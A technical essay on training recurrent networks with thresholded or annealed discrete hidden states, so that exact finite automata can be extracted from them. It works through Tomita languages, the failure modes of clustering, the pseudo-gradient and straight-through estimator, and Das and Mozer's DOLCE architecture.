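# Training recurrent networks with discrete hidden states so that automata can be read off them

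## Automata, recurrent networks and what exact extraction means

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and passes a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its state is one of a fixed, finite set, so a small table describes the whole machine and a person can check it line by line. Gradient descent fairly routinely trains recurrent networks from labelled examples, but people can't read the resulting weights. *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks* (Aichernig, König and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding an automaton with at most k states that fits a given sample is an NP-complete problem. In practice, the search time can grow very quickly with the size of the automaton.

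Researchers have therefore trained networks and recovered automata from them. Most group the hidden vectors after training and treat each group as a state. Since 1993, a smaller line of work has changed the training itself so that the hidden vectors take only a few values and the automaton can be read off the trained network.

### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ, which gives exactly one next state δ(s, a) for every state s and symbol a. The DFA accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly that set.

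Take the strings over 0 and 1 that never contain 000, a language that Omlin and Giles (1996) use as an illustration in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. To judge such a string, a machine has to track how many 0s the string currently ends in, and whether 000 has already come up. Four states are enough:

| State | What it records | On 0 | On 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
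| A (start) | no 0 at the end | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 at the end | C | A | yes |
| C | two 0s at the end | D | A | yes |
| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | no |

On 10010, the machine passes through A, B, C and A, ends in B and accepts. On 100010, it enters D at the third consecutive 0 and stays there. A rejecting state that the machine can never leave, like D, is called a dead state.

A Mealy machine emits an output symbol on every transition instead of marking some states as accepting. Aichernig and colleagues note that any DFA can be written as a Mealy machine that outputs "true" or "false". In the example, every transition into D emits "false" and all the others emit "true". Mealy machines suit systems that respond to each input with more than "true" or "false", such as a server that replies to messages.

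Minimization shrinks an automaton without changing its behaviour. Two states are equivalent, and can merge, if every continuation is either accepted from both or rejected from both. Suppose an automaton for the same language has a fifth state S for "nothing read yet", with the same transitions as A. Minimization begins by separating accepting from rejecting states, which gives {S, A, B, C} and {D}. On 0, C goes to D while S, A and B do not, so C splits off. Then B splits off, because a 0 takes it to C. S and A both go to B on 0 and to A on 1, so they merge. The remaining four states cannot merge further, because D is already rejecting, a further 0 leads to rejection from C but not from A or B, and 00 leads to rejection from B but not from A.

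The minimal automaton for a language is unique apart from the names of its states, so one can compare the extracted automaton with the intended one by minimizing both and checking whether they match.

### Recurrent networks

The basic recurrent network, the Elman network, computes

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ encodes the current symbol, hₜ is the hidden state after reading it, W and U are matrices of trained weights, b is a trained vector of offsets, and tanh squashes every entry into the range between −1 and 1. A classifier, often just one more layer of weights, turns the last hidden state into a verdict, accept or reject.

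A gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to control how much of the old hidden state it keeps. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has gates, but it passes a second vector, the cell state, from step to step along with the hidden state. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, call a network memory-less if it passes only the hidden state from one step to the next, so a GRU is memory-less but an LSTM is not. The name is a little misleading, since a GRU can store a lot of information in its hidden state, but the distinction matters a lot for exact extraction.

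A recurrent network with a yes-or-no classifier is a deterministic automaton, though possibly one with infinitely many states, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) observe in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*. The task is to find a finite automaton that behaves the same way.

### The Tomita languages

Much of the small-scale work uses seven regular languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. In the table, a star means "any number of repetitions, including none". The counts that include the dead state come from *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024). The counts without it come from *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), which treats the dead state as "undefined".

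| Language | Strings it contains | Minimal states, dead state counted | Dead state not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (10)* | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 | 4 |

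So a paper that reports three states for language 4 and a paper that reports four may describe the same machine. Definitions of the languages also vary. Some papers write a and b for the symbols, which doesn't change the language's structure. *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, defines language 5 as [(01|10)(01|10)]\*, or blocks of four symbols in which each half has one 0 and one 1. All such strings have even numbers of both symbols, but the pattern excludes some strings that also do, such as 00. The resulting language is smaller, and its minimal DFA has seven states instead of four.

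End symbols also change the number of states. If every string ends with a marker and can be accepted only after it, the machine needs an extra final state, and it needs a dead state even where the plain language has none. The running example goes from four states to five. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the seven DFAs between three and six states. An end symbol would produce exactly that range, though the paper may have used another convention. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020), a separator symbol starts each new string within one long stream. The machine can then leave the dead state, so that state must be included in the count.

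### Extraction after training, and how it fails

The usual method runs the trained network on many strings, records the hidden vector after every symbol, and clusters these vectors. It then tabulates the transitions between clusters on each symbol and minimizes the resulting automaton. Omlin and Giles formed the clusters by cutting the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which gives q^N boxes for a network with N units, and they followed only the first vector that landed in each box. As a baseline for their own method, Merrill and Tsilivis used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with 20 clusters, and chose each transition by majority vote.

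That baseline found the correct DFA for languages 1 to 6. For language 7 it returned a single-state automaton with an accuracy of about 57%, although the network had reached 100%. Clustering can therefore fail even when the network has made no mistakes on its tests.

Extraction by clustering can fail because two vectors in the same cluster may go to different clusters on the same symbol. Suppose a clustering puts states B and C of the running example into one cluster, K. On a 0, the vectors that belong to B stay in K and those that belong to C go to D, so no single table entry is right for both. Among random strings that have so far avoided 000, a single 0 at the end is nearly twice as common as a pair, so a majority vote makes K's transition on 0 lead back to K. The table records only this result, not the split vote. D becomes unreachable, and the extracted automaton accepts every string.

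Das and Mozer (1993), in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, attribute the problem to clustering the hidden states only after learning, which therefore takes no account of the clustering. Ordinary training does not push the hidden vectors into positions where clustering is safe. Even well-separated clusters can blur as strings grow longer, since hidden states may drift away from them.

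One response is to refine the clusters only where necessary. Weiss and colleagues do this with L\*, an algorithm that builds a DFA by asking a teacher to label strings and find errors in proposed DFAs. The trained network serves as the teacher. Their method compares each proposed DFA with a coarse partition of the hidden states and splits a cluster when the network's classifications show that it contains vectors that behave differently. They state that a DFA that agrees with the partition may still disagree with the network.

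### The condition for exact extraction

Write f(h, a) for the hidden vector that the network computes from hidden vector h and symbol a, and c(h) for the discrete state to which h belongs. Extraction can be exact if, for any two hidden vectors h and h′ that the network can reach and any symbol a,

c(h) = c(h′) implies c(f(h, a)) = c(f(h′, a)),

and if vectors in the same discrete state always receive the same verdict. In words, the next discrete state depends only on the current discrete state and the symbol, whatever came before.

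When this holds, δ(s, a) is simply the state that any vector in s reaches on a. The automaton and the network start in the same state, and if they agree after t symbols, the condition makes them agree after t + 1. They therefore agree on strings of every length, including lengths that nobody has tested. (Giving every vector a discrete state of its own would satisfy the condition trivially, so it is only of interest when the states are few.)

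For an ordinary network, one can look for violations by sampling. Oliva and Lago-Fernández started their trained networks from the points of one cluster, fed in one symbol, and found that the resulting points all fell in a single cluster. This is decent evidence, but it covers only the points they tried.

Discrete training can make the check unnecessary. Give every discrete state s a fixed representative vector r(s). After each step, discard the vector that the network has just computed and put the representative of its state in its place:

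hₜ = r(c(f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)))

Each discrete state now contains a single vector. The next step starts from r(s) whichever string led to s, so the next state is c(f(r(s), a)), which depends only on s and a. The condition therefore holds by construction. Wang and Niepert use essentially this argument for memory-less networks whose representatives are learned centroids.

Finding the automaton then takes very little work. Start from the representative of the start state, run the network for one step on each symbol, note which states come up, and do the same from every new state until no more appear. With k reachable states and m symbols this takes k × m steps. A network that has learned the running example with four states needs eight steps to fill in the whole transition table. There is no sample of strings to draw, no vote to take and no number of clusters to guess. (The initial vector needs a representative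 as well, or else it counts as one more state.)

The replacement must cover everything the network passes to the next step. If an LSTM replaces its hidden state with a representative but passes on its cell state unmodified, two visits to the same discrete state can carry different cell states and lead to different later states. A weighted mixture of representatives is not itself a representative, so for networks that pass on mixtures, the argument is exact only in the limit where one representative gets all the weight.

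### Matching the network and matching the language

Exact extraction guarantees that the automaton matches the network, but not that the network matches the target language. Suppose a network trained on the running example has instead learned to reject every string containing 00. Exact extraction returns a three-state automaton that also rejects those strings. The automaton describes the network perfectly but recognizes the wrong language.

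Weiss and colleagues applied their extraction method to networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test strings. Some of these networks had not learned the intended rule, and the extraction found strings that they misclassified.

An extracted automaton can also match the language but not the network. This can happen when a network handles short strings well but fails on long ones, and clusters taken from the short strings yield the correct DFA. Omlin and Giles trained networks on 1,000 strings from a language with a ten-state DFA. The average error was 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% on strings of 100. They wanted to recover the unknown language, so they looked for the extracted DFA that best approximated it. Different values of q could give different minimized DFAs from the same network, several of which fitted all the training strings. Different minimal DFAs accept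 different languages, so at most one of them can match the network exactly.

Many published scores measure only how well the extracted DFA matches the language. Wang and colleagues report how accurate an extracted DFA is on test strings and how often it is identical to the correct DFA, but neither figure directly measures whether it behaves like the network it came from. The difference between matching the language and matching the network matters most when training is incomplete. Dave and colleagues stopped training some of their networks early, so that none of these exceeded 90% accuracy. For languages 5 and 6, L\* extracted DFAs with more than 100 states from these networks, while clustering produced DFAs close in size to the minimal one. Dave and colleagues count this in favour of clustering.

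If the aim is to recover the language, that seems fair. But a half-trained network does not compute the language, and a small, tidy automaton may leave out the network's real errors. Weiss and colleagues take a large, complex automaton for a simple language as a sign that the network failed to learn the rule. It could also be an artefact of L\*, since Dave and colleagues found that the algorithm's results depend heavily on the first counterexamples it receives. Without an exact automaton for the same network, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

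## Hard thresholds in the feedback path

The simplest way to meet the condition for exact extraction is to put a threshold on every hidden unit, so that each unit can feed only two values back into the network. Zeng and colleagues did this in 1993, after seeing ordinary networks learn small automata and then fail on long strings.

### One weight matrix per symbol

They worked with second-order networks, a design that Giles and others had proposed for learning regular languages. In an Elman network, the current symbol only adds a term to each unit's weighted sum, and the matrix U that acts on the old hidden state is the same for every symbol. In a second-order network, the symbol selects the matrix:

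hᵢ(t) = σ( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ[xₜ] · hⱼ(t−1) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and w[0] and w[1] are separate weight matrices. Zeng and colleagues picture this as two ordinary networks that share their hidden units, where the input symbol selects which network is active. This picture fits automata well because a transition table has one column per symbol, and each matrix has to learn only one column. In their experiments, second-order networks learned the languages more easily than Elman networks did.

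One hidden unit, the indicator, also serves as the network's output. Its value should be close to 1 after an accepted string and close to 0 after a rejected one.

### Clusters that merge on long strings

Zeng and colleagues trained networks with four or five hidden units on 100 to 300 random strings, with maximum lengths between 10 and 20. The targets were Tomita languages 1, 4 and 7, their own version of language 5, and a vending machine that accepts a sequence of coins once the total exceeds 30 cents. During training, they recorded the hidden state after every symbol.

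The hidden states formed clusters in every run. A typical network learned "no 000" from 100 strings of up to 15 symbols in 52 epochs (passes through the training set), and by then it moved between well-separated clusters as it read each string. On test strings of up to 50 symbols, the hidden states began to leave their clusters after about the fifteenth symbol and ended up mixed together in the middle. The same thing happened in 14 of 15 trained networks, excluding the vending machine, which accepts every long string and so does not require a network to keep its states apart.

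Such drift can arise in a single unit that has to store one bit. Suppose each step changes the unit's value from s to σ(w(s − 0.5)), starting at 0.8 for one value of the bit and 0.2 for the other. With w = 3.8, the two values have moved to 0.58 and 0.42 after 15 steps, which a following unit with large weights can still distinguish. After 50 steps they are 0.51 and 0.49. With w = 6, they settle near 0.93 and 0.07 and stay there. The values stay apart permanently only if w is greater than 4, because the slope of the whole map must exceed 1 somewhere and the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4. Training on strings of at most 15 symbols does little to raise w above 4.

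Drift is common but not inevitable. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one way networks can generalize without limit from finite training.

Surprisingly, Zeng and colleagues extracted correct automata from their networks even though the hidden states drifted. They clustered the hidden states with k-means, but instead of tabulating the observed transitions, they set the network to the centre of each cluster, fed in one symbol and noted which centre was nearest to the result. After minimization, this gave the minimal automata of the target languages. But restarting from a centre at every step removes the drift. The automaton was therefore right on long strings that the network got wrong, so it did not accurately describe the network.

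### Why thresholding after training fails

Zeng and colleagues trained the "no 000" network as usual and added the thresholds only afterwards. Its accuracy on its own training set fell from 100% to 85%, and it did even worse on longer strings. A network that accepted everything would score about 62% on random strings with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 15, so the thresholds removed roughly two fifths of the trained network's advantage over a constant answer.

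Ordinary training puts the clusters wherever they happen to reduce the error. If two states have the values 0.6 and 0.9 on one unit and agree on all the others, a threshold at 0.5 merges them. The threshold also splits any cluster that straddles 0.5. Even a cluster that keeps its own pattern may lie far from the thresholded values, and training fitted the next step's weights to the original ones. Any error then feeds back into the network and affects every later step.

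In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) train recurrent networks of smooth functions, then round the functions to logic gates with three values (false, unknown and true). The networks predict whether a simulated agent in a maze will satisfy a rule about its future movements. Rounding each gate separately was inadequate because every choice of gate affects all later steps, so they change one gate at a time and keep the choice that best preserves the unrounded network's predictions over whole training sequences.

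Even with this more careful procedure, the effect on accuracy varies a lot between rules. In the variant that computes its training labels from rounded inputs, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 55.4% for one rule and from 74.9% to 55.8% for another, but rose from 69.4% to 70.4% for a third.

### Thresholds during training

Zeng and colleagues' solution was to have the thresholds in place from the start, so that the weights adapt to them. Each hidden unit now has two values, the sigmoid value h and a discretized copy S. The network processes a string as follows:

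1. Set S to 0.8 for the indicator unit and to 0.2 for all the others. (The empty string thus counts as accepted.)
2. On symbol xₜ, compute hᵢ(t) = σ( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ[xₜ] · Sⱼ(t−1) ) for every unit i.
3. Set Sᵢ(t) to 0.8 if hᵢ(t) is at least 0.5, and to 0.2 otherwise.
4. Feed the S values, not the h values, into the next step.
5. At the end of the string, compare the indicator's h with the target T, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The error is E = ½(h − T)².

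The starting values and the error formula come from a 1994 follow-up paper by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, *Discrete Recurrent Neural Networks for Grammatical Inference*, where they also attach an external stack to the network. They chose 0.2 instead of 0 for the low value because a unit at 0 would have no influence on the next step. After training, the sigmoid is no longer needed, since h is at least 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum is at least 0.

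Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in each weight would change the error. But S is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a small change in a weight almost never changes S, and the true gradient through S is zero. The pseudo-gradient gets around this. The network still computes with S, but wherever the chain rule asks for the slope of S, the training rule substitutes the slope of h. For any weight w, this gives

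∂hᵢ(t)/∂w ≈ hᵢ(t)(1 − hᵢ(t)) · [ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ[xₜ] · ∂hⱼ(t−1)/∂w + d ]

where h(1 − h) is the slope of the sigmoid. The term d covers the direct effect of w at this step. It equals Sⱼ(t−1) if w is the weight from unit j to unit i in the matrix now in use, and 0 otherwise. All the slopes start at zero, and the program carries them forward along the string.

The argument for using the sigmoid's gradient in place of the step function's is informal. The step function is flat on either side of the threshold, so its gradient there is zero and gives no information about how to change the input. The sigmoid rises in the same direction as the step and is steepest at the threshold, so its slope indicates which way to move the input to change the output and roughly how close the threshold is.

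### One update with numbers

For example, a network with an indicator unit and one helper unit accepts the string 01 when it should reject it. S starts at 0.8 for the indicator and 0.2 for the helper.

On the symbol 0, the helper's weights are 0.5 from the indicator and −1 from itself. Its sum is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so h = 0.55 and S = 0.8. Suppose the indicator's new S is 0.2.

On the symbol 1, the indicator's weights are −2 from itself and 1.5 from the helper. Its sum is −2 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which gives h = 0.69. This is above 0.5, so the network wrongly accepts.

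Now consider the helper's weight of 0.5. The pseudo-gradient for it is a product of simple factors:

- The helper's slope is 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.248. Multiplied by the input of 0.8, this gives 0.198. (The true slope of S would be 0 here, and the calculation would end.)
- The indicator's slope is 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 0.214. Multiplied by the weight of 1.5 and by 0.198, this gives 0.064.
- The difference from the target is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, so the pseudo-gradient of the error is about 0.044.

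With a learning rate of 1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.456, but the helper's sum is still positive, its S is still 0.8, and the error is unchanged. If the other weights stay fixed, the next four updates also lower the weight without changing the error. At the sixth update the weight drops below 0.25, the helper's sum turns negative, and its S jumps from 0.8 to 0.2. The indicator's sum becomes −2 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, its h falls to 0.475, and the network rejects the string.

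### Results on small automata

With the same four hidden units and the same kind of training set as before, the thresholded network learned "no 000". Zeng and colleagues found six different patterns of S values, which gave a six-state automaton. Some of these patterns represented the same state, and minimization reduced the automaton to the correct four states. The other languages gave similar results. In the 1994 paper, a network trained on a ten-state machine yielded 15 states, which minimization reduced to the correct ten.

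Thresholded networks took about 30% more epochs to train, on average, than ordinary ones. But in the two plotted runs on "no 000", the thresholded network took 27 epochs and the ordinary one took 52, which suggests that single runs vary widely. The 30% is also hard to interpret because the two kinds of network stopped training under different conditions. An ordinary network stopped when its error on every string was below 0.2, so its indicator had to be above 0.8 or below 0.2, whereas a thresholded network stopped only when it had zero error on every string.

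If "zero error" means that the indicator is on the right side of 0.5 for every string, it is arguably an easier condition than the ordinary network's, which requires every string to be classified correctly with a margin. A smaller tolerance would have lengthened the ordinary networks' training and might have removed the difference. Zeng and colleagues say that the figure applies to this specific tolerance.

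The main gain was on long strings. *Discrete recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference* (1994) describes the learned representation in its abstract as "provably stable" and equates this with 100% accuracy on strings of any length. Stability alone doesn't guarantee that accuracy, since a thresholded network can be stable and still have a wrong transition. For the languages above, though, the minimized automata matched the targets, so those networks are correct on strings of any length.

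### Exact extraction and the number of states

Extraction is exact here because the patterns of S values serve as the representatives in the general argument, and whether a string is accepted depends only on whether the indicator's S is 0.8. The starting values are also 0.2s and 0.8s, so the initial vector adds no extra state. The "no 000" network has six patterns, and computing its whole transition table takes twelve single steps.

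A network with n two-valued units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so four units allow 16 states. The automaton includes only the patterns that the network can reach from its starting pattern, which is why the extraction found six states and not 16. A network needs at least four units to represent a ten-state minimal automaton, because three units allow only eight patterns.

A network may need more units than that minimum, though, because of limits on what each unit can compute. Each unit's next value depends on whether a weighted sum is positive, and no single sum can be positive exactly when two other units differ. The formula also has no constant offset, so a unit that receives input only from itself, with weight w, can't alternate between its two values. Its sum is either 0.2w or 0.8w, which always have the same sign.

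Every recurrent network run on a computer is technically a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) gives a general bound of 2^(kD) joint values for D units with k bits each. Four ordinary units at 32 bits each allow 2¹²⁸ states, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Listing every state becomes practical only when thresholds reduce k to 1.

One can object that hard thresholds discard most of the network's capacity. Zeng and colleagues reply that an ordinary network's ability to distinguish states may start high but falls towards zero as strings get longer. This reply is fair for the 14 networks that drifted, but it is weaker for ordinary networks that keep their states apart, and it doesn't help with tasks that need more than a few discrete states.

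In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer tried this kind of rigid quantization as a baseline and described it as moving each hidden state to the nearest corner of a hypercube. Training can change which corner stands for which state, but the corners themselves are fixed in advance.

### From pseudo-gradient to straight-through estimator

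The training rule is also useful outside automata learning. In the abstract of *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) suggested using it for other networks with hard thresholds. Goodman and Zeng (1994) applied it to networks without feedback in *A learning algorithm for multi-layer perceptrons with hard-limiting threshold units*, and argued that the pseudo-gradient always points downhill when there is one hidden layer. That argument doesn't settle the recurrent case, where the signal passes through 15 layers of thresholds for a string of 15 symbols.

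The modern name, "straight-through estimator", comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), which credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimator treats the threshold as if its output equalled its input, which drops the factor h(1 − h) in the gradient. In the worked example, dropping this factor for the helper makes each step about four times as large, and the helper flips at the second update instead of the sixth.

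Bengio and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps the factor, which is essentially the 1993 rule except that their units fire at random with probability h. They got better results without the factor, but the task was image classification with no recurrence, so the result is weak evidence about which version is better for learning automata. They note that the estimator is biased, and that it is guaranteed to have the right sign for a single layer but not through several.

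Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s. They next mention Hinton's lecture and leave out the 1993 work.

Terminology is still unsettled, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) uses "straight-through" only for the version without the factor and calls smooth replacements such as the sigmoid "surrogates", so by its definitions Zeng and colleagues used a surrogate gradient. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) trains on/off gates with the factor p(1 − p), where p is a sigmoid value. This rule has the same form as Zeng and colleagues' rule, but the paper calls it straight-through.

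Other work tries to avoid the substitution. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) trains with a smooth function in place of each hard step, then swaps in the step after training. This resembles the shortcut that failed in 1993, but the smooth function is designed for the swap, and the paper reports little loss of accuracy.

### Recent networks with discrete hidden states

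Much current work on low-precision recurrent networks discretizes the weights instead of the hidden states. *HadamRNN* (2025), for example, uses the straight-through estimator to train a recurrent matrix whose only adjustable part is a vector of −1s and 1s. This saves memory, but binary weights alone don't limit the hidden state to a few values, so they don't make it possible to read an automaton off the network.

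The network in *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) ends up with a discrete hidden state. During training, each unit computes a weighted mixture of smooth versions of all 16 two-input logic gates. Afterwards, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, and the network passes on only 0s and 1s. On English-to-German translation, this final step lowered accuracy from 30.9% to 27.7%, even though training had included a penalty that pushes the inputs towards 0 or 1. A GRU reached 34.2%.

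Such a network meets the condition for exact extraction, but the part that reads the source sentence passes on about 32,000 binary values, so the bound of 2ⁿ states is useless in practice. Damera and colleagues use much smaller networks, with 11 to 15 three-valued units. Eleven units allow at most 3¹¹ (177,147) states. A computer could list that many, but a person could hardly check them line by line unless few were reachable or minimization merged most of them.

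## Clustering that hardens as the error falls

Hard thresholds fix in advance the points that states can occupy. In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer let the states move during training. They called their network DOLCE, short for *Dynamic on-line clustering and state extraction*, which later became the title of the journal version (Das and Mozer, 1998).

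DOLCE is a second-order recurrent network with an extra module after the hidden layer. The module replaces each hidden vector with a cleaned-up version, and both the output and the next step use only that version.

### True states plus noise

Das and Mozer assume that the task needs a finite set of true states, each a point in the space of hidden vectors. Every hidden vector the network computes is one of these points plus Gaussian noise. The noise comes from weights that are still slightly wrong, so it should shrink as training improves them.

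Modelling the deviation as Gaussian noise is more convenient than accurate. With fixed weights, the same string always produces the same deviation. Gaussian noise also has no preferred direction, whereas the drift described in the previous section moves states steadily towards each other. But DOLCE cleans up the vector after every symbol, so it only has to handle the error from a single step.

Suppose there are H hidden units and T true states, with centres c₁ to c_T. Centre i has a prior probability qᵢ and a spread σᵢ. The density of hidden vectors is then a mixture of T Gaussian bumps:

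p(h) = Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ(h), where gᵢ(h) = (2πσᵢ²)^(−H/2) · exp(−|h − cᵢ|² / 2σᵢ²)

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that an observed vector h came from true state i:

P(i | h) = qᵢ gᵢ(h) / Σⱼ qⱼ gⱼ(h)

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice is the centre with the highest posterior probability. Passing on that centre would make the state discrete at once, but the choice jumps from one centre to another and is flat in between, which is the same obstacle that hard thresholds create. During training, DOLCE therefore passes on the average of all the centres, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

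h̄ = Σᵢ P(i | h) cᵢ

If all the priors and spreads are equal, the weights are a softmax over negative squared distances, with σ² as the temperature. This is close to the formula used in state regularization.

### Two centres, two spreads

Take a single hidden unit with centres at 0.2 and 0.8, equal priors and equal spreads. The posterior probability of the upper centre simplifies to a sigmoid:

P(0.8 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6(h − 0.5)/σ²))

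If the unit's value is 0.6 and the spread is large, σ = 0.5, the upper centre gets a weight of 0.56, and the module outputs 0.44 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.54. A value of 0.7 becomes 0.57. Both outputs are close to the midpoint between the two centres, and different inputs still give different outputs.

With σ = 0.1, the upper centre's weight for 0.6 rises to 0.998 and the output is 0.799. A value of 0.7 gives 0.800. The two outputs differ by about a thousandth, so both values now count as the same state.

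The spread σ also determines whether the module helps against drift. The module's slope is steepest halfway between the centres, where it equals 0.6²/(4σ²). This exceeds 1 only if σ is less than 0.3, half the distance between the centres. The drifting unit from the previous section, with a feedback weight of 3.8, lowers a stored value of 0.8 to 0.76 in its first step. With σ = 0.1, the module moves that back to 0.8 with an error of less than a millionth, so the drift does not build up. With σ = 0.5, the module would turn 0.76 into 0.59 and make the drift much faster.

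### Squared error and entropy

Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights together with the centres, spreads and priors. The cost has two parts:

cost = E + λ · (−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

E is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct verdict at the end of a string. The other term is the entropy of the priors, weighted by a constant λ. Neither term measures how well the mixture fits the observed hidden vectors. Training moves the centres to wherever they reduce the error, so the "density" is really a way to decide how to clean up a vector.

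The entropy term removes unnecessary states. Das and Mozer start with more centres than they expect to use, all with the same prior. Four equal priors have an entropy of 1.39, three have 1.10, and a single remaining centre has 0. The term also penalises duplicates. If two centres with priors of 0.2 represent the same state, merging them into one with a prior of 0.4 lowers the entropy by 0.28. The thresholded network of Zeng and colleagues had no such penalty and kept its duplicates.

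The entropy term alone would reduce every machine to one state. Only the squared error term prevents the loss of necessary states, including rare ones, so λ has to be small enough for the error term to outweigh the entropy term. If a run has too few centres to reach zero error on the training set, Das and Mozer restart it with more.

The formulas also suggest that this pruning has to happen early. Suppose the centre at 0.2 has a prior of 0.1 and the centre at 0.8 has a prior of 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the boundary between them is at −0.42, below any value a sigmoid unit can take, so the weaker centre never gets the larger weight. With σ = 0.03, the boundary is at 0.497, almost halfway between the centres. A centre with a tiny prior can therefore act as a full state once the spreads are small, if the network still produces vectors near it.

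### The annealing rule

DOLCE starts with large spreads and shrinks them as training succeeds. Das and Mozer write each variance as

σᵢ² = exp(aᵢ)/β

where aᵢ is a trained number for each centre and β is shared by all of them. They set β in proportion to 1/E, so every variance is proportional to the training error. They tried several schedules and found that DOLCE was robust to the choice.

If all the constants are 1, the two spreads in the example correspond to errors of 0.25 and 0.01. An error of 0.25 is what a network gets by answering 0.5 to every string. For two centres with the same spread, the odds between them are

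P(i | h) / P(j | h) = (qᵢ/qⱼ) · exp( (|h − cⱼ|² − |h − cᵢ|²) / 2σ² )

If h is closer to cᵢ, the exponent is positive and grows in proportion to 1/E. With equal priors, halving the error squares the odds. For the value of 0.6, the odds are about 400 to 1 at an error of 0.01 and 163,000 to 1 at 0.005. As the error approaches zero, the odds grow without limit, so the nearest centre receives all the weight for any nonzero priors. If the spreads differ, "nearest" means nearest after dividing each distance by that centre's spread.

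As the error approaches zero, the network approaches a limit where it can pass on only T different vectors and satisfies the condition for exact extraction. A real run stops slightly short of this limit. At an error of 0.001, hidden values within about 0.008 of the midpoint between two centres still produce a mixture in which neither centre has 99% of the weight. Switching to the MAP choice after training hardens the network and removes these mixtures. The extracted automaton then matches the hardened network exactly, but the hardened network could differ from the trained one on a string that passes through a hidden value near the midpoint.

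Hardening also makes the module flat almost everywhere, like a threshold, so gradients through it vanish. Unlike a threshold, though, DOLCE has useful gradients while the error is high and states still need to move, and it loses them when there is little left to correct.

Because the rule depends only on the training error, DOLCE hardens just as readily around a wrong automaton that fits all the training strings. It also can't harden fully if the training labels contradict each other, since the error then never reaches zero.

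Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, says that extracting a finite-state machine from such a network is trivial if training succeeds. He traces the idea of inducing clusters during training to a 1991 paper by Das and Das, but Das and Mozer cite that paper as an example of clustering after training.

### The five-way comparison

Das and Mozer tested DOLCE on the seven Tomita languages, with the same narrow version of language 5 that Zeng and colleagues used. Each language had one fixed training set of 50 to 150 strings, half in the language and half not. The longest training strings had 5 to 10 symbols, depending on the language. The test used 3,000 other strings, split the same way, so a network that always gave the same answer would make 1,500 mistakes.

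They compared five methods, all with the same underlying network, and averaged ten runs with different initial weights for each method and language:

| Method | When it forms discrete states |
|---|---|
| No clustering | never |
| Rigid quantization | at every step of training, at fixed corners |
| Learn, then quantize | after training |
| Unsupervised DOLCE | during training, without regard to the network's error |
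| Supervised DOLCE | during training, with centres trained to reduce the error |

Supervised DOLCE is the mixture model described above. The unsupervised version groups the hidden vectors with Forgy's algorithm, a clustering method that also chooses the number of clusters. It then passes on a blend of each hidden vector and the centre of its cluster, in proportions set by the current error.

Both versions of DOLCE made fewer mistakes than the other three methods, and the supervised version consistently did better than the unsupervised one. Das and Mozer give no overall ranking of the other three.

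DOLCE's advantage over rigid quantization is the most informative of these results. A network with hard thresholds cannot drift, so DOLCE must have done better by finding automata closer to the target language, not by being more stable. Perhaps the entropy term favours small machines, or soft states are easier to rearrange than fixed corners. The comparison doesn't include a run of DOLCE without the entropy term, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

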